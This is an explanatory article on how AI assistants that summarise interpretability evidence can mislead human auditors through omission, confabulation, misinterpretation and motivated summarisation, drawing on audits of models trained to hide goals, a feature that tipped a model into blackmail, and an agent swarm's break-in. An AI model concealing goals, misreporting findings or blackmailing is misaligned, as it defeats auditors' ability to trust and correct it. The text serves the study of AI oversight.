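# Risks when an AI assistant reports interpretability findings to human auditors

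## How evidence from inside a model reaches an auditor through an AI assistant

An alignment audit is a systematic search for unwanted tendencies in an AI model, such as flattery or a concealed goal. Auditors question the model and read its answers. If they have access to its weights, they can also examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and interpretability is the field that tries to make sense of those numbers. There are far too many for a person to read, so auditors increasingly have a second language model run the interpretability tools, select results and write them up. The *target model* is the model under audit. The *assistant* is the language model that retrieves, interprets or summarises evidence about the target for a human auditor, and *interpretability evidence* means the records that tools make from the target's internals. The auditor knows those internals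 mainly through the assistant's report, and a fluent report gives few outward signs of its errors.

An auditor may ask an AI assistant whether a model is hiding an objective, and the assistant may work through thousands of records and answer in three paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) ran an audit much like this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, in which researchers had planted a secret. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases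 and conceal that behavior.

The assistant, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the target and, depending on the run, inspect its internals or search its training data. In a typical successful run, it asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read descriptions of the target's internal state across the reply until it found some that labelled the behaviour a known reward-model bias. Those descriptions appeared most often at the marker that opens the target's reply. The run ended when the assistant submitted its report. No human auditor had to make a decision based on the report. Instead, Claude Opus 4.6 graded it against a rubric that two of the researchers had tuned on 22 reports they graded by hand, so the score measures only whether the report contained the right answer.

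### What the tools can show

An *activation* is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). A single number in the list rarely means anything, so interpretability tools work with the whole list. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with the rhyme "starving rabbit". They wanted to know whether the activation at the line break already represented the word "rabbit".

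The *logit lens* takes an activation from a middle layer and directly applies the model's final matrix, which normally turns the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This produces a ranked list of tokens. If "rabbit" ranked near the top at the line break, that would suggest the model was planning to use the word. The lens can only output single tokens, so it works poorly for states that have no one-word name. Newer lenses use other methods to read concepts from intermediate layers. The J++ lens, from the October 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, detects the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the Jacobian lens it builds on.

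A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) breaks an activation into a few active features. Researchers train an encoder and a decoder together to approximate an activation h as a weighted sum, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed direction, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and nearly every f is zero. The features are unlabeled at first, so a person or, more often now, a language model reads the text snippets that activate each feature most strongly and writes a label such as "rhyming animals". An SAE can show which concepts are active at a token, but not that the model used them.

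To test whether a model's output depends on an activation, researchers change the activation. In *activation patching*, they run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. If it does, that place in the network carries information the output depends on. *Steering* adds a direction to an activation instead of replacing it, so h becomes h + α‖h‖Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ is the direction and α the strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a direction leading from "rabbit" to "mouse" and added it at the line break. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhyme, though fewer than 80% of the completions ended in "mouse" or "house" because some were garbled. When they overwrote the whole activation at the same spot, Opus 4.6 went on rhyming as before. In the older Haiku 3.5, overwriting at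 a layer where earlier work had located the planning produced "mouse" consistently. An auditor can therefore hardly use a report that "patching found no effect" without knowing the layer and the position.

Two newer tools produce text directly. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) turns an activation into a description and rebuilds the activation from that description. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

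### Four steps from activation to report

Tools convert the internals into readable records. The assistant then selects which records to look at, interprets them, and writes the report.

Converting activations into a record limits what the assistant and the auditor can know. In the Haiku audit, assistants with an SAE could cite a feature for chocolate in recipes, but they found none for reward-model bias itself, and the SAE did not reliably raise their success rate. The SAE's training data had contained none of the invented documents. Different kinds of record can also show different things. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) compares an ordinary SAE, which reads one token at a time, with one that reads the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. In one exchange, a chatbot wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest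 token-level features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-level feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An auditor would prefer the turn-level record here, but it loses detail. On a test of how well the features single out one turn among ten, the turn-level SAE scored 74% and the token-level one 95%. The failure specific to conversion is a record that misdescribes the activation. A label may be too broad or wrong, and a tool that writes free text may produce a *confabulation*, a fluent claim about the target model that the evidence does not contain.

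An assistant can miss useful evidence in a tool's output when it chooses what to examine. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours and not to confess them, then had an investigator agent examine each model. In one group of models, an agent that could only chat never found one of these behaviours, a subtle resistance to AI regulation. When given an SAE tool that listed the most active features across 50 ordinary prompts, the agent picked out clusters about AI governance and regulatory frameworks and designed questions to follow them up. But such lists are long, and the agent does not know beforehand what it is looking for. Agents also tended to call a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to conversation.

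In the Haiku audit, assistants that could search all of the target's training data did worse than assistants that could search only the earliest part, which contained the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to the assistants' strong prior that misalignment comes from the later stages of training, which led them to concentrate their searches there. The resulting failure is called *omission*, which means that an important finding was available but the assistant did not tell the auditor about it.

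An assistant can misread a record even when it has the right one. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features, from a tool related to the SAE, that both fire on the word "green" when someone asks a model the colour of grass. Their top examples and the words they promote look alike. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other has no effect because it mostly serves numerical colour codes in web pages. The researchers collected ten groups of such lookalikes, with three to five features in each, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the output. They scored the place of the correct feature as (rank − 1)/(candidates − 1), so 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. With the standard descriptions, Opus scored 0.446, barely better than chance. With information about which later features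 each candidate feeds into, its score improved to 0.355.

Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers chose them to be confusing, but similar groups do occur in audits. Claude Haiku 4.5 has several "desperation" features, and amplifying only one of them made the model switch from refusing to blackmail someone to doing it. The others seemed to concern talk about desperation. An assistant that reports "a desperation feature was active" may therefore be accurate and still mislead its reader about the cause of the behaviour. A steering experiment can expose this failure, called *misinterpretation*, even when examining the label more closely cannot.

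In the last step, the assistant condenses its remaining findings into a report. The AuditBench agent, for example, kept a running log of observations and at the end had to cut its hypotheses to ten at most. Omission and confabulation can both occur again here. So can *motivated summarisation*, which is distortion that leans consistently one way because of what the assistant was trained to favour or is trying to achieve. The auditor can't tell from the finished report which of the four steps affected a finding. If the report never mentions a concealed goal, the target may have no such goal, the SAE may have had no feature for it, or the assistant may have never opened the right record, opened it and taken it for noise, or noted it and cut it for length.

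### Why auditors hand over the reading

The most obvious reason to use an AI assistant is the volume of evidence. According to Anthropic, even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or word choice and are irrelevant to safety. Describing activations in prose doesn't reduce the volume. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so a 1,000-token transcript produces half a million tokens of commentary at a single layer.

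Investigations that don't examine a model's internals can also produce more material than people can read. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe how METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated a break-in by a swarm of AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the transcripts and warned in its report that these AI analysts were often unreliable. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Because transcripts are in English, a person who doubts a summary can check it against the original, which is much harder to do with a list of feature activations.

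The cost of using language models to interpret features has also fallen far enough to make this the default. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, estimated that labelling 1.5 million SAE features of the small model GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 (roughly half a cent per label) with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. As a result, a language model has usually interpreted the evidence once before it reaches the assistant.

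Skilled auditors are also scarce. Anthropic said it built auditing agents in 2025 because each audit takes researcher time, the number of models to audit is growing, and it is nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors to test a method statistically. An agent can also repeat an audit exercise without remembering the answer, which a human cannot do. On the hidden-goal exercise that the Haiku audit later adapted, Anthropic's investigator agent succeeded 13% of the time when working alone, and more often when many ran in parallel. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses.

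Demand for evidence from inside models is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an auditor who reads only the written reasoning sees less of how the model solved them. Recent cases of misbehaviour also raise the question of what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

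The value of evidence from a model's internals is less certain than this demand suggests. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked agents to predict how a model's behaviour would change after an edit to its prompt. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. In the Haiku audit, by contrast, NLAs helped assistants find the root cause even without training data to search. The difference may be that the Haiku model was concealing a motive that its transcripts did not state. Evidence from internals is probably worth the effort mainly in such cases, where an auditor also has the least other evidence to check the assistant's report against.

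### Asking the model to explain itself

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes having the model being studied teach people about itself. The paper defines agentic interpretability as a conversation of many turns in which the model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it. The model keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help them understand the model better. One imagined example is a conversational version of the chess program AlphaZero that notices a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and sets puzzles that lead the player towards a concept no human has yet mastered.

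Kim and colleagues also suggest a way to test the teaching. After the conversation, the person sees new inputs and predicts a property that a function f assigns to an input x and an output y, such as whether the model would refuse the request. The score is how often the prediction matches f(x, y). This works only where someone can query f independently. Otherwise, Kim and colleagues use results, such as whether the chess player's rating goes up.

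One objection is that a conversation leaves nothing for other people to examine. To address this, Kim and colleagues recommend that the model write a summary at the end, like the notes of a meeting. This is a large change for an auditor, because the target model now writes the report. The audit becomes a *self-audit*, in which the assistant is the target model, a copy of it or a close relative.

Kim and colleagues write that their method sacrifices completeness for interactivity and may miss important behaviours of a model that is trying to mislead its user. For high-stakes work, such as auditing for deception or hidden goals, they think "inspective" methods, which examine a model's internals without relying on its cooperation, may be better. Even with an honest model, some problems would remain, because models have little insight into why they do well on one task and badly on another, and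 a model's picture of its user can change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

For deceptive models, Kim and colleagues suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers would talk with the model while disabling or amplifying parts of its internals, much as neurosurgeons talk with a patient who is awake. A lying model would have to keep its answers consistent with what the interventions revealed. Kim and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical and report no trial of it. It would also need someone other than the model to interpret the results of the interventions. If a single assistant writes up both the conversation and the surgery, the report can omit a contradiction between them.

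Neel Nanda, one of the paper's five authors, was more reserved in a comment about it. He credited the ideas to Been Kim and said that one of his main goals was still to interpret potentially deceptive AIs robustly. He guessed that this was not the comparative strength of agentic interpretability. He was attracted to the baseline because, in internal experiments, careful prompting had often settled a question without SAEs. He worried that AIs with better models of human psychology would also be better at deceiving people, and he would hesitate to see the techniques become standard practice before there are better solutions to deception. He expected companies to end up doing something similar anyway.

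## What it means for a report on model internals to be faithful

An auditor wants a faithful report, whether the target model explains itself or a separate assistant reads the evidence. The word "faithful" covers both whether the interpretability evidence reflects the target model and whether the report reflects that evidence. Interpretability researchers who call an explanation faithful usually mean that it matches the model, while researchers who study summaries usually mean that the text matches its source.

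A report can match the recorded findings and still misdescribe the model. Suppose an SAE feature has the wrong label, and the assistant copies that label into its report with a correct citation. Only an experiment on the target model can expose the mistake, because the report agrees with its citations.

### Does the evidence reflect the target model?

One way to test an explanation of a model is to use it to predict what an intervention will do. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) base their definition of faithfulness on this test in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. An explanation that attributes part of an answer to an internal concept implies how much the answer's score should change when someone changes that concept. Their *agreement* condition is |Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δℓ is the observed change in the score, Δℓ̂ is the change the explanation implies, and ξ is a tolerance.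 Their *validity* condition requires that training has prepared the model for states like the one the intervention creates. Otherwise, the observed change may only show how the model reacts to an unfamiliar state.

Popular interpretability tools do not guarantee faithful explanations by this standard. A probe, a small classifier that reads a concept off activations, shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different random starting points find different features. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which builds interpretability into training, so the comparison favours their own approach. They accept that the usual tools can succeed in a given case. They also point out that an explanation may predict the effect of every intervention correctly while its label misleads, as when an internal variable labelled "sports" also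 encodes information about gender. This matters for an assistant that works mainly from labels.

Research on circuits shows that interventions have their own problems. A *circuit* is a small part of a network that supposedly carries out one task, such as identifying which of two people in a sentence received a drink. To score a candidate circuit, researchers keep its components running, replace the signals from the rest of the network, and measure how closely the output matches the whole model's. A common score is F = −E[KL(p_M ‖ p_S)], where p_M and p_S are the output probabilities of the whole model and of the circuit, KL measures how far apart they are, and E averages over prompts. A higher score supposedly means a more faithful circuit.

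In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this score is higher for the better of two circuits of equal size. In most tasks, they judged a circuit by how often it gave the same answer as the whole model on new prompts. They ran four automatic search methods on small pretrained language models and compared pairs of circuits from the same method. Depending on the method, the worse circuit got the higher score in 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs.

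Choosing wrongly lost only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points of Q on average in tests that replaced the outside signals with signals from other prompts. Replacing them with zeros could make the results much worse. On circuits for comparing years, which the researchers had deliberately edited, the misranking rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the average loss was 25.5 points.

Geng and colleagues suspected that the replaced signals from outside the circuit caused the misrankings, because the circuit's components still receive them as inputs. They selected 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the original signals, which reversed the ranking in 96 of them. They call a circuit "better" if it reproduces the model's behaviour more closely, and they acknowledge that it might do so by a different mechanism from the model's. Still, an assistant that reports "circuit A had the highest faithfulness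 score" can be accurate and yet give its auditor the weaker explanation. The auditor needs to know at least what replaced the outside signals.

Evidence that reflects the target can still mislead an auditor. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra audit small networks that predict death after a brain haemorrhage. They trained the networks on simulated patients, so they knew which relationships the data contained. Some networks had one planted relationship involving laboratory values, and others had none. With a tool for running calculations, Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs on networks that had one. In 21 runs on networks without one, it raised no false alarms under the researchers' rule, which ignored effects below a set size.

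Yet Astra listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per run in those empty networks. These relationships were present in the networks, as changes of about 0.3 to 0.5 in the predicted log-odds of death across a laboratory value's whole range, and Astra reported their sizes correctly. But the simulation that generated the patients contained no such patterns. Training had also left systematic artefacts. Networks that had learned a threshold in one laboratory value also contained interactions between it and other values, which again had no basis in the simulation. The same artefacts appeared in three networks trained on different resamples of the same patients, so keeping only the structure common to all three would not have removed them.

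Astra's reports were faithful in both senses. The wiggles were in the networks, and the reports described them correctly. An auditor would have been wrong to take the wiggles for facts about patients or for something the networks' developers had intended. The largest of these networks had only 38,401 weights. A large language model probably contains far more accidental structure, and an assistant that reports all of it accurately may overwhelm the auditor.

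### Support, coverage and evidence dependence

To compare a report with its evidence, break the report into claims small enough to check one at a time, and list the important findings in the evidence. This gives two ratios:

support = claims that the cited evidence bears out ÷ all claims in the report

coverage = important findings that the report passes on ÷ all important findings in the evidence

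Suppose an audit has 200 records, 5 of which contain important findings. The assistant's report makes 20 claims, 18 of which are supported by the records they cite, and it includes 2 of the 5 important findings. Support is 18/20 = 0.9 and coverage is 2/5 = 0.4. An auditor who spot-checks citations will find that nine in ten hold up, but won't learn that three important findings are missing, because an omission leaves nothing in the summary to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. Coverage also takes more work to measure than support, because someone has to know what all 200 records contain instead of only checking the citations for 20 claims.

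Counting rules also affect the score. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) divides supported citations by all citations, so a claim with no citation doesn't lower the score. It would if the score were divided by the number of claims instead. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, use stricter rules for a competition in which AI systems wrote cited reports from news stories. A sentence counts as supported only if each document it cites fully supports it, and a finding counts as covered only if the report mentions it in a sentence that its citations support.

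Human assessors did most of the scoring for the short reports. No system covered more than about 23% of the findings on the assessors' lists, and the system with the highest coverage had a support score of 31%. The system with the highest support, 64%, covered 18%. Reports were limited to 2,000 characters, which reduced coverage, and the subject was news, so an auditor shouldn't expect the same rates. The competition does show that the two measures can rank systems differently and that scores depend on the grader. One system's coverage was 50% when a language model graded it and 23% when people did.

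Lawrie and colleagues also combine the two ratios into their harmonic mean, which is 0.55 for the 200-record example. A report with support of 0.4 and coverage of 0.9 would also score 0.55, but its auditor would need to distrust its claims rather than look for omissions. It is therefore better to keep the two ratios separate in an audit.

Neither ratio reveals whether the assistant used the evidence. That takes a comparison between what it writes with the evidence intact and what it writes after someone has altered it. For a claim c, evidence E and altered evidence E′,

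evidence dependence = P(c in report | E) − P(c in report | E′)

Suppose the assistant reports a concealed goal in 9 of 10 runs. Someone then replaces the relevant records with harmless ones, and the assistant still reports the goal in 8 of 10. Evidence dependence, the drop in the reporting rate, is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so the claim comes almost entirely from something other than those records. This test requires replacing every record that shows the goal. If two records show it and only one is replaced, the assistant may be right to keep reporting it, and a low score would be misleading. High dependence doesn't prove that a report is accurate, because an assistant that consistently misreads its records also depends on them.

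### Plausible, correct and calibrated reports

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable to people. A persuasive explanation can have little to do with how the model reached its answer, so auditors learn least from plausibility, even though it is the easiest property for them to judge.

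*Correctness* is whether a claim is true of the target, and it depends on the evidence as well as the report. If one in five of the cited records misdescribes the target, only about 14 of the 18 supported claims in the example will be true. Correctness is also hard to score because the reference answer may be wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an AI agent's explanations of circuit components with those published by human researchers. Earlier work had described one component as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 further texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A grader using the published label would have marked the agent down, perhaps unfairly.

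A report is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, calls for models' explanations of themselves to be calibrated, with confidence that reflects how much information the model gathered. Calibration applies only to the claims a report makes, so an assistant could express the right amount of doubt about 20 minor features and still omit the model's concealed goal.

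### Which findings count as important

Coverage depends on a list of important findings, some of which matter much more than others. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then remove or falsify the most important piece of information in each answer. On open-ended questions, removing that information barely changed a score that counts every claim equally. The share of claims that a trusted source supported went from 83.62% to 83.58%.

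Counting only the vital claims in an answer didn't help, since a deleted claim can't be counted. That score went from 82.69% to 82.88%. Coverage did react. On questions with a single answer, removing the key fact lowered coverage of all findings from 27.71% to 19.13%, and coverage of vital findings alone from 52.44% to 27.45%. To catch omissions, then, the weights belong in the coverage formula:

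weighted coverage = Σ wᵢpᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the importance of finding i, and pᵢ is 1 if the report includes it and 0 if it doesn't. In the 200-record audit, suppose one of the five important findings is a concealed goal with weight 10 and the other four each have weight 1. A report that includes two of the lesser findings scores 2/14, or 0.14. A report that includes the concealed goal and one lesser finding scores 11/14, or 0.79. Without weights, both would score 2/5, or 0.4.

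The score can therefore vary widely depending on importance weights that somebody has to choose. Wanner and colleagues used a language model to label what was vital and left open where finer weights should come from. *OmitEHR* (2026), a method for finding omissions in hospital summaries, learns importance from clinicians' past summaries. Auditors of AI models have no comparable archive, and if earlier auditors overlooked some kind of finding, weights learned from their reports would give it too little importance. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) considers ranking facts by how many documents mention them, but warns that this can miss essential facts that appear in only a few. In an audit, such a ranking could miss a concealed goal that appears in only three of 200 records.

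*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) has people sort facts into those a good answer must have, should have and should avoid. Something like this suits an audit best, with the auditor setting the weights before reading the report, based on the harms the audit is meant to find. The assistant should not set them, because if it wrongly judges a finding to be trivial, it will leave that finding out of both the report and the list of important findings, and its coverage will look perfect. Auditors can't list findings they don't yet know of, but they can decide in advance that any sign of concealment outweighs any quirk of formatting.

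### Hard cases

Suppose a report correctly concludes that the target exploits reward-model biases, as the Haiku model did, but cites features that concern recipe layout. Those features don't support the conclusion, and this error is easy to score as long as the citation is visibly irrelevant. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a less visible version, in which a model already knows the answer and then looks for a document that agrees with it, so the citation is correct even though the answer never depended on it.

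Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found a small model attaching citations in this way. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited a passage about Ledger. They then copied four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon, where a reader who looked it up would have found the expected words and checked no further. Citations moved like this for 14% and 15% of cited sentences on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. They grant that the model may have been obeying the instruction to answer from the passages, since the words were now there.

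Their experiment also shows why evidence dependence needs its second term. In one variant, they put the copied words into a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage 79% to 90% of the time with the copied words and every time without them, so the first rate alone would wrongly suggest that adding the words had a strong effect.

A correct guess made without reading the evidence can do well on every measure except dependence. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, what it knew about a well-known circuit in GPT-2. Without running any experiments, it listed the components by position and gave the function of each. It never mentioned recognising the task while working as the agent. Such an agent could write a correct report, attach suitable records and include all the important findings, yet tell its auditor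 nothing about the target that wasn't already published. If it did the same with a new model that had an unknown flaw, it would confidently describe some other model. Haklay and colleagues also scrambled the agent's experimental results to test how much the agent relied on them.

Dropping a caveat for brevity can look like an omission or a false claim. Suppose the record contains "patching at layer 20, at the line break, had no effect" and the report shortens this to "patching had no effect". The shorter sentence passes if a grader accepts partial support, but it fails under the strict rule that Lawrie and colleagues use, because the record supports only a narrower claim. The strict rule is right for audits because a null result from patching holds only for the layer and position tested. Language models do tend to drop such caveats. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites work by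 Peters and Chin-Yee, who found that AI summaries of scientific studies often left out details that limited a study's scope and overgeneralised its conclusions.

The definitions work least well on a summary that is accurate in every sentence but misleading as a whole. Usually such a summary omits a finding, which lowers its weighted coverage. But a report could have perfect support and coverage, stating all five important findings, and still place the concealed goal in the fourteenth of 20 sentences, between two remarks about punctuation. One remedy is to write down the overall impression as a claim ("this model has no serious problems") and check it against all the evidence. Another is to compare the decision someone makes after reading the report with the decision someone makes after reading the records, although this requires someone with time to read all 200.

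## Invented detail when activations are put into words

An AI assistant can cite its source correctly and still give the auditor an invented detail from a prose description of an activation, just as it can with a wrong SAE label. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) write these descriptions unprompted, while activation oracles write them in answer to questions, and the wording of a question can itself cause errors.

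### How an NLA learns to describe activations

An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the target model. The *verbaliser* receives an activation h in its prompt, in a slot where a word would normally go, and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, without the text the target was reading, and outputs a guess ĥ at the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimise the average squared distance between the original and the guess:

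L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

They first scale every activation to length 1. They report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L ÷ E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. An NLA that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error were 0.15, FVE would be 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

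The reconstructor learns from examples that pair descriptions with the true activations it should predict. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes descriptions, the reconstructor predicts the activation from each, and training makes the descriptions that led to smaller errors more likely. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its starting point, which helps keep the text readable.

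This process can't start from plain copies of the target, because a model that has never received an activation in place of a word outputs nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both parts a *warm start*. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a language model would use to predict the next words. They trained the verbaliser to write these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the lists. The warm start alone brings FVE to 0.3–0.4. But Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so its lists are guesses about what another model might be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. Without the warm start, some early runs degenerated into garbled text even though FVE increased.

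FVE can rise while the text becomes nonsense because the loss only compares the original activation with its reconstruction. The description affects the loss only through the reconstructor, which learns what the verbaliser tends to write. If the verbaliser wrote "a passage about cats" for every passage about dogs, the reconstructor could learn to output dog activations whenever it read "cats", and the loss would be just as low. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that even a false description can contain enough information to identify an activation, so a successful round trip doesn't show that the description is true.

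Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by changing only the warm start. In one run, they told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. Its summary of an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art placed the craft's origins in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The NLA trained from these summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one with a normal warm start. At the end of training, a judge rated 0.7% of its claims about the text as true, against 7.6% for the normal NLA. The normal NLA's rate had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning. In another run, every summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage. Training took fewer than 100 of its roughly 780 iterations to remove that sentence. Reinforcement learning apparently removes words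 that don't help the reconstructor but keeps false ones that do.

The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual data. The reconstruction scores may also have been nearly tied because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA that learned from only the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns that word, still reached 0.67. A short accurate passage may account for most of the score even when the rest of the description is wrong. Whether or not this explains the near-tie, an auditor can't use a good reconstruction score to decide which sentences to believe.

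Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence against a worse possibility, that the two parts of the NLA had developed a code hidden in the wording. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on what the sentences ordinarily mean. The sentences can still be false, because the ordinary meaning of a false statement about a related subject can also help identify an activation.

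### How often the descriptions are false

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into claims and checked each one against the text, though it occasionally made mistakes. According to figures cited by Zhang and Turner, claims about the theme of the text were true 64% of the time, claims about a named entity 28%, and claims about a specific detail 24%. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real chronicle that the text did not mention.

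The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Two patterns give readers some help in identifying these claims. When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several tokens were more often true than claims that appeared once. The researchers also deleted claims one at a time, and deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim that was related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one, so related false claims do improve the reconstruction. The results were noisy on individual transcripts, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

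Later work on open models found higher rates. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released and found that the preceding text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of their claims. Even so, a judge that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. In one example, the text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of a man with the stage name Jonn Hart. The description gave Kristopher Ellis, then suggested Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but a reader would still correctly gather that the text was revealing someone's real name. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a separate evaluation in which nearly every description contained at least one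 claim that the context contradicted.

When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found that their rate stayed flat. The two studies used different models and measures. Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it, so their count could include some true claims about what the model expected to come next.

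They trace part of the problem to the loss. For activations of length 1, the smallest error any reconstructor can achieve after reading description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that z could be describing. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing north, south, east and west. The statement "it points east or west" is true and rules out half the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, so the best achievable error is still 2, the same as with no description at all, and training gives the statement no credit. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor recover the activation from a noisy copy with the help of the description. The statement is now useful, because the noisy copy can settle whether the direction is east or west. Across the three models, Flow-NLA lowered the share of contradicted or unsupported claims from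 78–84% to 61–73%, which still leaves most of them without support.

A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the accuracy of each description during training. When they used these grades as a reward from the beginning, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Using them only for the last 50 iterations made the claims substantially more accurate with little loss of detail. Longer training without such a reward had mixed effects. Reconstruction kept improving, but scores on two of their tests, one on the method behind a mathematical answer and one on the period of a book, declined after the first 100 iterations.

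In all these studies, researchers could check only claims about the text, such as its theme, its names or how it continues. Auditors most want claims about the model's inner state, but Bazzani and Mossing's grader, for example, gave these neither credit nor penalty because it had nothing to check them against. If a description includes the claim that the model suspects it is in a test, no passage in the transcript can confirm or refute it, and such claims could be wrong more or less often than claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also put more trust in themes and repeated claims when they read about a model's thinking, but all their evidence for doing so comes from claims about the text. Repetition could mislead an auditor here, because a verbaliser that tended to report suspicion in every transcript that looked like a test would repeat the mistake across many tokens.

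Another approach is to check claims against the activation instead of the text. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) checks whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it, and uses newly fitted probes as a second way to read the same activation. Dingeto explicitly leaves aside whether the target used the information.

### Evidence that NLAs are informative

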